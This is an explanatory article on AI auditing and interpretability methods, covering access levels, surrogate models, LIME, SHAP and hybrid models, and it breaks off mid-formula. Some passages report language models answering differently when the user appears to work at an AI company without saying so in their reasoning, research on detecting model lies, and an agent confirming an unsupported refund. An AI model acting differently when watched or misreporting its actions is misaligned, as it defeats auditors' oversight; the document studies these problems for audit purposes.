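# Audit and interpretability tools for AI systems, and simpler models used to explain complex ones

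## What auditors and deployers need to know about a model

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against a stated claim, expectation or standard. For example, a bank may have to show that its credit model treats two groups of applicants alike, or a hospital may want to know whether a model that analyses scans will work on its own patients. Auditors need to find out how the system behaves, and often why, but many systems are too large for a person to read through. Auditors can use tools that send the system test inputs or inspect its internal workings. They can also fit a simpler model that imitates the system and read that model instead.

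### Who audits, and what they ask

The definition comes from *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book from MIT Press, which Diakopoulos (2026) quotes in *Auditing AI Behavior*. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, gives a narrower account in *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), in which an auditor has no direct access to a system's internals and probes it to infer from its outputs how it works. The account in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is broader. For companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, it says an audit also covers the company's records and practices and relies on non-public information. Metaxa's version is too narrow for an auditor whom the developer lets look inside, so the wider sense is the better guide.

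An audit, broad or narrow, needs something definite to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires a claim, a scope (which components are included) and criteria for deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. "The classifier is robust" is too vague to test, so the claim should be more like "The classifier keeps 90 per cent accuracy when the tester adds a specified amount of noise to a specified set of images".

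Four parties carry out audits: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who uses it and has often bought it from someone else; outside auditors, including specialist firms, academics and civil society groups; and regulators, who check compliance with rules. Internal audits help to improve code and data before release, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) outsiders do not regard them as credible. Diakopoulos would rather call it an "evaluation" when a product team checks its own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to the pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. Having outside auditors work on site may not solve this problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a badge and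 a desk come to see the staff almost as friends.

Auditors and deployers need to know much the same things about a model. They need to know what it computes over the whole range of inputs it will receive, where it is wrong and for whom, and why it gave a particular output in a particular case. They also need to know whether another auditor with the same material would reach the same conclusion.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why agreement between auditors belongs on the list. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool had marked as high risk. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that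 a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group. Both sides relied on the same data but disagreed about what fairness requires, and understanding the model better would not have settled that disagreement.

### From a scorecard to an agent

How hard the questions are depends first on how much of the system a person can read.

Anyone can work out by hand what a points-based scorecard computes and why it gave a particular output. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a scorecard, fitted to data on biopsy patients, that estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. An irregular shape adds 4 points, an oval shape subtracts 2, a spiculated (spiky) margin adds 2, a circumscribed (sharply bounded) margin subtracts 5, and an age of 60 or over adds 3. A short table converts the total into a risk. A 65-year-old with an irregular, circumscribed lesion scores 2, a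 risk of 50 per cent; at 55, the same patient would score −1, a risk of 28.6 per cent.

Even so, reading a card shows only how that card works, not which card is right about a patient. Liu and colleagues print a second card for the same data that is about as accurate as the first, but drops the line for oval shapes and adds a point for an age of 45 or over. For a 65-year-old with an oval, circumscribed lesion, the first card gives a risk of 13.8 per cent and the second gives 21.9 per cent.

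Boosted trees are a standard choice for tables of records. The method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a hypothetical model of 200 trees, each four questions deep. A prediction for one patient could involve up to 800 yes-or-no tests, and a single measurement from an exercise heart test might appear in 30 trees at 15 different cut-offs. A reviewer could read any one of these tests but could not follow how they all add up. The paper measures the work of auditing a whole model by counting the conditions a reviewer would have to read. On one dataset with 30 features, the count passed 12,000 for an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people choose for its transparency. People accept opaque ensembles because they predict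 better. Leo Breiman, who devised random forests (another way of combining many trees), wrote that on interpretability "they rate an F". *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) quotes this and adds that ensembles are significantly more accurate than single trees.

A neural network multiplies its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a patient's record, by numbers called weights and passes the results through a series of layers. The intermediate results are called activations. Someone who has the file can print every weight and activation, but a single weight or activation rarely corresponds to a condition such as "aged 60 or over". One image classifier from 2017 identified horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on horse pictures. Nobody would have found this by reading the weights, and the classifier's accuracy on similar pictures would have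 looked fine.

A language model is a neural network that generates text, so an auditor can read its answer and often a chain of reasoning written before it. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Features to Actions* that this reasoning may not reflect what caused the answer, and can be both persuasive and misleading. It can also become less informative from one generation of models to the next. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied only who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do this, so an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would miss why the answers changed.

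In most current systems, an agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system, receives the result and chooses the next step. It leaves a log of its actions and their results, called an execution trace. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) finds that these traces are often too long and complex for a person to inspect, but their contents can be checked. Its method splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it uses the agent's next action to determine whether the agent is treating a requirement as met, and compares this with the evidence in the log. For example, it would flag an agent that confirms a refund when nothing in the log supports one.

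Traces also reveal failures that older methods miss. Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. On a plain classification task, it ranked the features stably (a rank correlation of 0.86). On agent tasks, including airline customer service, it showed which kinds of behaviour were associated with failure overall, but not which rule a particular run had broken. A language model that labelled the traces could identify the broken rules. By its labels, inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The model did not know how the runs had ended, which removes one source of bias, but the figure still depends on how accurately it labelled them.

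### Levels of access

What an auditor can learn also depends on the access the developer grants. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get no more than this. With access to output probabilities, the auditor also sees the numbers behind an answer, such as the 0.51 behind a credit model's "refuse" or the probability of each word a language model could have written next. The auditor can then estimate how often a behaviour will occur without repeatedly sampling the model. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Access to code, training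 data and internal test results is separate, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* calls it "outside-the-box".

Many writers call the middle level of access "grey-box", but they define it differently. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses the term where the provider also returns a probability. Charnock and colleagues extend it to access to some activations and to further training on the evaluator's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the prompts, logs and tool-call records that a deployer of somebody else's model holds. A deployer with full logs and an evaluator with probabilities would therefore both count as "grey-box", though they could answer quite different questions. Writers also disagree about who has which level of access. Vadlamani and colleagues say regulators have grey-box or white-box access,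 whereas *AI Forensics* treats a regulator who arrives after an incident as its typical black-box investigator.

Some audits benefit more from extra queries than from deeper access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so an auditor needs little beyond those outputs to estimate it. Another task was to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different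 input. The auditing network did no better than chance when it saw only predictions, however many queries it had, but did much better than chance with access to raw scores and hidden layers.

Access to a language model's internals made an auditing network much better at detecting lies, but mostly lies of the kinds it already had examples of. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random lie above a random honest reply. With one layer of activations and 100 transcripts, the network reached 0.92, against 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. With full access and the most data, a network that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and more access made it worse on some of those.

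### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

An auditor who cannot interpret a complex model directly, called the target model, can build a surrogate model, which is a separate and usually simpler model from which people draw conclusions about the target. A surrogate is trained to predict the target's outputs rather than the real outcomes. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) trains its surrogates to reproduce a random forest's predictions and, for comparison, trains a decision tree on the original outcomes. Similarly, a tree that predicts which applicants a bank's model will refuse is a surrogate for that model, while one that predicts who will default is an alternative to it. A global surrogate has to match the target on all inputs, and a local surrogate only on inputs close to one case.

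Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the target's on a stated set of inputs. For decisions it is the agreement rate: if the two give the same verdict on 940 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 94 per cent. For scores the usual measure is R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(target score − surrogate score)² / Σ(target score − mean target score)²

R² equals 1 when the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 when it does no better than giving everyone the target's average. Fidelity depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. If the target approves 94 applicants in 100, a surrogate that approves everybody has 94 per cent fidelity but gets every refusal wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists two more specific measures: fidelity within each class, for imbalanced data like this, and fidelity on inputs close to the case being explained, for local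 surrogates.

High fidelity to a model also does not show that a surrogate predicts real outcomes well. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely tracked neural networks but predicted real outcomes worse than the networks did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

Faithfulness is a different property: whether an explanation names what really drives the target model's output. Matching outputs do not guarantee it. Suppose a lender's model and its surrogate are these:

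- Target model: refuse if the applicant lives in the northern district.
- Surrogate model: refuse if the applicant earns less than 20,000.

Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants from the northern district, and an auditor explains it with a simpler model that rejects anyone earning less than 20,000. If everyone in the auditor's sample from the northern district earns less than 20,000, and everyone else earns more, the two models agree on every applicant. The simpler model's fidelity is 100 per cent, and the auditor wrongly reports that the bank lends by income rather than address. A well-paid applicant from the north would expose the error, but the sample contains none, so the auditor would have to think to make one up.

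Some writers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They also show that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The sufficiency test keeps only the words that an explanation picks out and checks whether the model's score holds up. The comprehensiveness test deletes those words and checks whether the score falls. For example, a film review might contain both "terrible" and "awful", either of which is enough for a negative verdict. An explanation that names only "terrible" does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "awful" is still enough for a negative verdict after "terrible" is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, which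 have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. The use they consider is the notice of principal reasons that American lenders must by law send to people they refuse. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion, that a faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that standard, whether the income explanation is faithful depends on whether the related inputs include any well-paid northerners.

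Attributions also depend on a comparison. On the scorecard, a feature's contribution is its points, but for a complex model it depends on whom the applicant is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the leading reason for an unfavourable score changed to revolving credit when the comparison group became accepted applicants with more similar payment histories, even though the model and the applicant stayed the same. A lender who states a main reason without the comparison group leaves out part of the explanation.

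Two ideas about choosing tools need testing against evidence. The first is that tools should scale with the system's complexity, from a pencil for a scorecard to software that reads activations or traces for language models and agents. Results from Goyal and colleagues count against the simplest version of this idea. Their fairness and manipulation audits both examined small classifiers with five inputs, but only the manipulation audit needed more than the predictions. The second idea is that a simple model can explain a complex one. This requires a surrogate that is short enough to read and right about the target's reasons on the inputs that matter, and such a surrogate may not exist for a given target.

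## How a simple model is fitted to a complex one

The procedure for finding a surrogate that is both short and accurate is much the same for every target model, though nobody can know in advance whether one exists. The procedure needs only black-box access, so it works on both boosted trees and neural networks. (Methods that swap simpler parts into a neural network need white-box access.) Engineers also use "surrogate" to mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation, which can itself be a black box, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

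### The global recipe

Fitting a global surrogate takes four steps:

1. Choose the inputs, which may be real past cases, invented ones or a mixture.
2. Send each input to the target model and record the output.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a short decision tree or a points table, to those outputs.
4. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting.

Because step 3 fits the surrogate to the target's outputs, the surrogate should also copy the target's mistakes. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes keeping the black box to make decisions and using a decision tree trained on its predictions to explain them. An auditor can also fit a second transparent model to the real outcomes and compare it with the surrogate. Some recent methods use a language model to write the surrogate.

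Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who earn at least 40,000 a year and have either debt under 10,000 or savings of at least 20,000. An auditor cannot see this rule but can test the model on 1,000 applicants. The model refuses all 500 who earn less than 40,000. Of the other 500, it approves the 400 with debt under 10,000. Of the remaining 100, it approves the 40 with savings of at least 20,000 and refuses the other 60.

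A surrogate with one question, "is income at least 40?", approves those 60 people, whom the model refuses, and matches the model on the other 940, so its fidelity is 94 per cent. Adding a second question, "is debt under 10?", raises fidelity to 96 per cent. The surrogate then refuses everyone with high debt, including 40 people with savings whom the model approves. Adding a third question, about savings, makes the surrogate match the model on all 1,000 people.

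The overall fidelity of 94 per cent can mislead, because the 500 easy refusals supply more than half of the agreement. Among applicants with incomes of at least 40, the one-question surrogate agrees with the model 88 per cent of the time. Among the 100 of them with high debt, it agrees only 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. More generally, when one subpopulation dominates the data, a single global fit leans towards it and represents the minority badly, as Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Context-Adaptive Inference*.

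Each extra question makes the surrogate harder to read, so the fitting procedure has to weigh length against fidelity. A common way is to choose the surrogate that minimises

share of inputs on which surrogate and target disagree + λ × number of questions

where λ is a price per question that the auditor sets. In the lending example the three surrogates cost 0.06 + λ, 0.04 + 2λ and 3λ. If λ is below 0.03, the three-question surrogate is the cheapest, and if λ is above 0.03, the one-question surrogate beats the other two. No price ever selects the two-question surrogate, although it is the obvious choice for a reader who can manage two questions but not three. To get it, the auditor has to impose a limit of two questions instead of a price. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) found the same gap in a related problem in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, where they give a dataset of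 just seven points on which no price recovers one of the best trade-offs.

Finding the best surrogate of a given size can also take a lot of computation. With 30 features, there are over a billion possible subsets. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, explain that such problems are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance quickly. Modern solvers can still solve many large instances, including sparse regressions with up to 100,000 candidate features. Most everyday tools take shortcuts, such as growing a tree one question at a time, which can miss a smaller surrogate that fits just as well.

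### How TREPAN chose its queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an early algorithm for fitting a decision tree to a trained neural network. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data near the bottom of the tree, because each question divides the remaining cases into smaller groups. An algorithm that fits a tree to a network can avoid this problem by generating as many new cases as it needs and using the network to label them.

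Before TREPAN adds a question to the tree, it invents cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point. In the lending example, only 100 real applicants reach the branch "income at least 40, debt 10 or more", but an auditor could ask the model about 900 invented ones. Craven and Shavlik had the algorithm consider at least 1,000 cases, real and invented, for every question. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can produce combinations that no real applicant has. The tree may then include questions that are relevant only to those unrealistic cases.

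TREPAN also works out where the next question would help most. It gives each end point of the tree the score

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at that point. After the income question, the low-income branch scores 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the other branch scores 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, so TREPAN would extend the second. After the debt question, the high-debt branch scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The score is simply the disagreement that a branch still contributes to the total. TREPAN stops extending a branch when the network very probably gives every case there the same label, and it stops altogether at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments. A single question may combine several conditions, as in "at least two of these three hold", so 15 questions can take longer to read than the number suggests.

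Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned from the real outcomes. All figures are percentages on test cases.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
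| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The trees that imitated the network predicted the real outcomes better than the trees trained directly on those outcomes, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees used 10 questions on average and C4.5's used 155. The linear surrogates in *Faithful to What?* did not always predict outcomes better than models trained directly on them. On promoters, the TREPAN tree classified the DNA correctly more often than it agreed with the network, so an auditor could mistake it for a good account of the network because it makes sense biologically.

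Later researchers varied TREPAN's design. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists one version that keeps TREPAN's sampling but grows an ordinary tree from the results, and another that replaces sharp cut-offs with fuzzy ones. TREPAC, the algorithm in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), uses learning theory to estimate how many labelled cases the tree needs. As a case study, the paper uses TREPAC to look for gender bias in BERT-family language models.

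### LIME and the width of a neighbourhood

A global surrogate for a large model may need more questions than anyone will read. A local surrogate, fitted near one case, has an easier job. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and gets the target's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model in which the copies most like the original count most. Formally, it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

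Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the target's output for the copy z, D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original case x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, in practice a limit on the number of words or patches in the explanation. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02 when σ is 1, so it hardly affects the fit, but a weight of 0.78 when σ is 4.

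LIME can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of LIME. An explanation based on patches of an image cannot show why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. And if the complex model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

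The surrogate's explanation depends on the width of the neighbourhood. For example, suppose a lender's model approves an applicant with an income of 80, debt of 5 and savings of 5. If the copies vary enough for some debts to pass 10 while all incomes stay above 40, the surrogate indicates that debt matters and income does not. In a much wider neighbourhood, some incomes fall below 40, so income matters too. In a very narrow one, the model approves every copy, so nothing appears to matter. Each surrogate is accurate within its own neighbourhood, but an applicant who receives only one cannot tell which neighbourhood it describes.

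Changing the width can reverse an explanation. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses the curve y = x sin x + 10 as a toy example. At x = 3 the curve has a slope of about −2.8, but a straight line fitted with equal weight to every point between 0 and 10 has a slope of about 0.36. An auditor would report that raising x lowers the output if they used the first slope, and that it raises the output if they used the second.

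Changing the width can alter LIME's explanations on real data too. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that LIME's coefficients for tables of records settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. If the model being explained is linear, those values are proportional to its true coefficients, and features the model doesn't use get zero. But for a nonlinear model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width increased. More copies would not have fixed this, because the settled value depends on the width. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports the same reversals in text. In *s-LIME* (2022), a width of 0.1 reduced every coefficient to zero for a random forest trained on wine data.

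Researchers disagree about how wide the neighbourhood should be. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width, well away from the region where coefficients vanish or behave erratically, and they consider the default (which grows with the square root of the number of features) satisfactory. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) object in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that a neighbourhood of the default size "cannot be regarded as truly local". In the simulations of *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), where the true structure was known, smaller widths recovered it more clearly. No method for choosing the width is widely accepted when the structure is unknown, but an auditor can repeat the fit at several widths and distrust any coefficient whose sign changes.

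### SHAP and the choice of background data

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaces LIME's distance weights with weights from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the calculation starts from a reference case, switches the features one at a time to their values in the case being explained, and measures how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched, taken over every possible order of switching.

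For example, the lender's model approves an applicant with an income of 60, debt of 5 and savings of 30. The reference is a refused applicant with an income of 30, debt of 15 and savings of 5. The three features can be switched from the reference values to the applicant's in six orders. The output changes from 0 (refuse) to 1 (approve) once income and at least one of the other two features have been switched. Switching income changes the output in four of the six orders, and switching debt or savings does so in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 0.67 for income, 0.17 for debt and 0.17 for savings.

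Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit gives the same numbers. The inputs to the fit are all the mixtures of the two applicants, coded 1 for a feature that has the applicant's value and 0 for one that has the reference value. With M features, a mixture that takes k of them from the applicant gets the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k))

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The formula gives infinite weight to the two unmixed cases, so the surrogate has to match the target exactly on both. With three features, all the true mixtures have the same weight, 1/3, and the best linear fit is 0.67 × income + 0.17 × debt + 0.17 × savings. With ten features, a mixture that takes a single feature from the applicant weighs 70 times as much as one that takes five. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing these values, also credits the weighted form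 to Charnes and colleagues, who published it in 1988.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that no other additive explanation has all three properties they considered desirable. One is that the contributions add up exactly to the output. Another, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These properties do not make the surrogate accurate on the mixtures. With the applicant's income and the reference applicant's debt and savings, the surrogate above gives 0.67, while the lender's model gives 0. A sum of three separate contributions cannot express "income and either low debt or savings", so a reader could not recover the lender's rule from the scores.

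The choice of reference affects SHAP values as much as the choice of width affects LIME's explanations. Suppose the auditor compares the same applicant with someone the model refused despite an income of 60, because of debt of 15 and savings of 5. Income now scores 0, and debt and savings score 0.5 each. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. If each unit of income adds 0.02 to a score, an income of 50 contributes +0.2 against a background average of 40 and −0.2 against an average of 60.

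In practice, software usually averages over many reference cases, called background data, and tests only a sample of the mixtures. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the resulting explanations vary in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept the model and the case fixed and ran SHAP five times, with a fresh random sample of 100 background cases each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the comparisons between runs. On two small datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, the feature that most often ranked first did so in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Part of the variation may come from the random choice of mixtures, which the researchers could not fully control.

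*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, reports that the choice of reference data has negligible impact as long as its distribution matches the training data. The two findings are compatible because *RelShap* considers which large dataset supplies the reference, while Hwang and colleagues drew small samples from a single dataset, and samples of 100 can differ by chance. Condensing the background into a few typical cases made the runs agree much better, but on the large credit dataset, the top three features then differed markedly from those computed with the full training data in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. SHAP values can therefore be repeatable even if the software did not use the comparison the auditor intended.

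### Nonlinear local surrogates

If a straight line fits badly even close to the case, the surrogate can use a line that bends. HF-LIME, built by Shrestha and colleagues, changes LIME in two ways. It draws the altered copies from inside the neighbourhood, whereas LIME draws them from the whole range of inputs and gives the distant ones little weight. It also replaces the straight line with hinge functions, which are flat up to a threshold and slope after it. A hinge could show, for instance, that debt has no effect up to 10 and counts against the applicant beyond that.

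The tests of HF-LIME covered five datasets, three types of target model and six neighbourhood widths. Each test used 50,000 points drawn from the neighbourhood to measure the typical gap between the surrogate's predicted probability and the target's (the root mean squared error). HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8 per cent below LIME's. Comparison with LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits a straight line, helps to separate the effects of the two changes. LEMON's error was 47 per cent below LIME's, so better sampling accounts for most of the gain. HF-LIME's error was a further 32 per cent below LEMON's.

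How much the bends help depends on the target. These are the errors on the credit dataset:

| Target model | Width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| Random forest | LIME's default | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
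| Neural network | LIME's default | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

Hinges cut LEMON's error by 38 to 60 per cent on the random forest. They made little difference on the neural network at the two larger widths, and an error of 0.3 in a probability is too large for an explanation a lender would give an applicant. LEMON beat HF-LIME in a few settings, including a neural network trained on breast cancer data at the default width (0.228 against 0.287). Shrestha and colleagues state that hinges are about as interpretable as a straight line, but they did not test this with readers or report how many hinges their explanations contained. Other local methods use a random forest as the surrogate, which may fit better but leaves the auditor with another model that is too complex to read.

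### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate can also become more accurate by giving answers for fewer inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs for which it gives an answer. In the lending example, the rule "refuse if income is under 40" is always right about the applicants it applies to, but it applies to only half of all applicants.

| Surrogate | Questions | Coverage | Fidelity where it answers |
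|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if income is under 40; otherwise no answer | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Refuse if income is under 40; otherwise approve | 1 | 100% | 94% |
| Refuse if income is under 40; approve the rest if debt is under 10; otherwise no answer | 2 | 90% | 100% |
| Refuse if income is under 40; approve the rest if debt is under 10; otherwise refuse | 2 | 100% | 96% |
| The lender's full rule | 3 | 100% | 100% |

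Suppose the auditor limits the surrogate to two questions. One option is a surrogate that is always correct for 90 per cent of applicants and gives no answer for the rest. Another answers for everyone and is correct for 96 per cent. The first is usually better for explaining individual decisions, because nobody receives a false reason and everyone can see whether the rule applies to them. Estimating how many people the lender approves requires an answer for every applicant, so the auditor needs the second, although its estimate is 400 and the true figure is 440.

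LIME and SHAP explanations also have low coverage, but they come without a statement of where they stop applying. Schwartz and colleagues complain that users of local approximations typically do not know how accurate the approximations are or over what region they hold. The complaint about accuracy is a little harsh, since Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that software can measure the fit on the altered copies and show it to the user. But Schwartz and colleagues are right about the region, because a LIME explanation comes with a width but no rule for deciding whether it also applies to a second applicant.

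### Hybrid models

A deployer can use the coverage idea to make decisions by building a hybrid model, in which simple rules decide the cases they cover and a complex model decides the rest. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) proposed an early version with one set of rules for positive decisions, another for negative ones, and a black box for cases that match neither. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) reproduce an example trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. Its rules predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes, and reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest makes the prediction for everyone else.

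Where the rules apply, there is no gap between explanation and decision, because the rule makes the decision. But a hybrid is a replacement for the original model, so it does not tell an auditor what that model was doing. Its training also has a different aim from a surrogate's. Schwartz and colleagues, who build hybrids from decision trees, minimise

error against the real outcomes + λ × share of cases deferred + γ × number of end points in the tree

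where "deferred" means passed to the complex model, and λ and γ are prices that the designer sets. Suppose the lender's complex model is always right. In the high-debt branch, a rule that refuses everyone is wrong about 40 applicants in 100, so the tree should defer the whole branch if deferring one case costs less than 0.4 of an error.

On 15 real datasets, growing an ordinary tree and then choosing which branches to defer gave error rates within 0.6 percentage points, on average, of two more elaborate methods. Schwartz and colleagues had expected to need a tree-growing method that takes deferral into account from the start. Gaps of up to 10.9 points appeared on several small datasets, but no method was consistently better. The elaborate methods did better on an artificial dataset where the complex model was accurate in some regions and poor in others. This makes sense because, if the complex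 model is equally good everywhere, any branch that the tree handles badly is a suitable one to defer.

One hybrid, tested on bird photographs, uses a neural network to convert each photograph into concepts that people can understand, and a decision tree to name the species from those concepts. The hybrid matched the accuracy of a system with an opaque final stage, and the tree decided 57 per cent of cases itself. Even in those cases, the tree explains only the last step, because a reader still cannot see how the network found the concepts.

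Hybrids raise a question of fairness, because they may give some groups readable decisions more often than others. Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are under 30, and so are 80 of the 100 deferred applicants. The rules then decide 60 per cent of the younger applicants' cases and 97.5 per cent of everyone else's. Jabbar Zare and colleagues call this difference, here 37.5 points, the interpretability coverage disparity. They tested four ways of training hybrids on three datasets and found substantial disparities when both parts of the model handled a sizeable share of the cases. Some people's treatment was also arbitrary, because hybrids with about the same accuracy differed on whether to give them a readable rule or send them to the black box. For training methods that use exact search to find the best rules, adding a limit on the disparity reduced it significantly, with only a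 marginal effect on accuracy and rule length.

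## Tools for neural networks and language models

LIME and SHAP change parts of an input, record how the output changes, and fit a small model to the results. Both can be used on a language model, but its answers are text and vary from run to run, so auditors often use tools that query the model without fitting a second one. With white-box access, an auditor can also read the activations, alter them, or replace part of the network with a readable substitute.

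### Removing and swapping words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest query tool deletes one token at a time and records the change in the output. If deleting "terrible" from a film review lowers the probability of a negative verdict from 0.95 to 0.40, the word scores 0.55. The auditor gets the original text with each word shaded by its score. Redundant words can make these scores misleading, and the comprehensiveness test has the same problem. In a review with both "terrible" and "awful", each word scores zero because the other is enough to produce the same output.

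A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so comparing one answer before a change with one after it is not enough. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare batches of answers instead. Their method swaps a token for a close substitute, collects many answers to each version of the prompt, and converts every answer into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two differently worded recommendations of radiation therapy then count as nearly the same answer. In its simplest form, a token's sensitivity is

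average similarity among answers to the original prompt − average similarity between those answers and answers to the altered prompt

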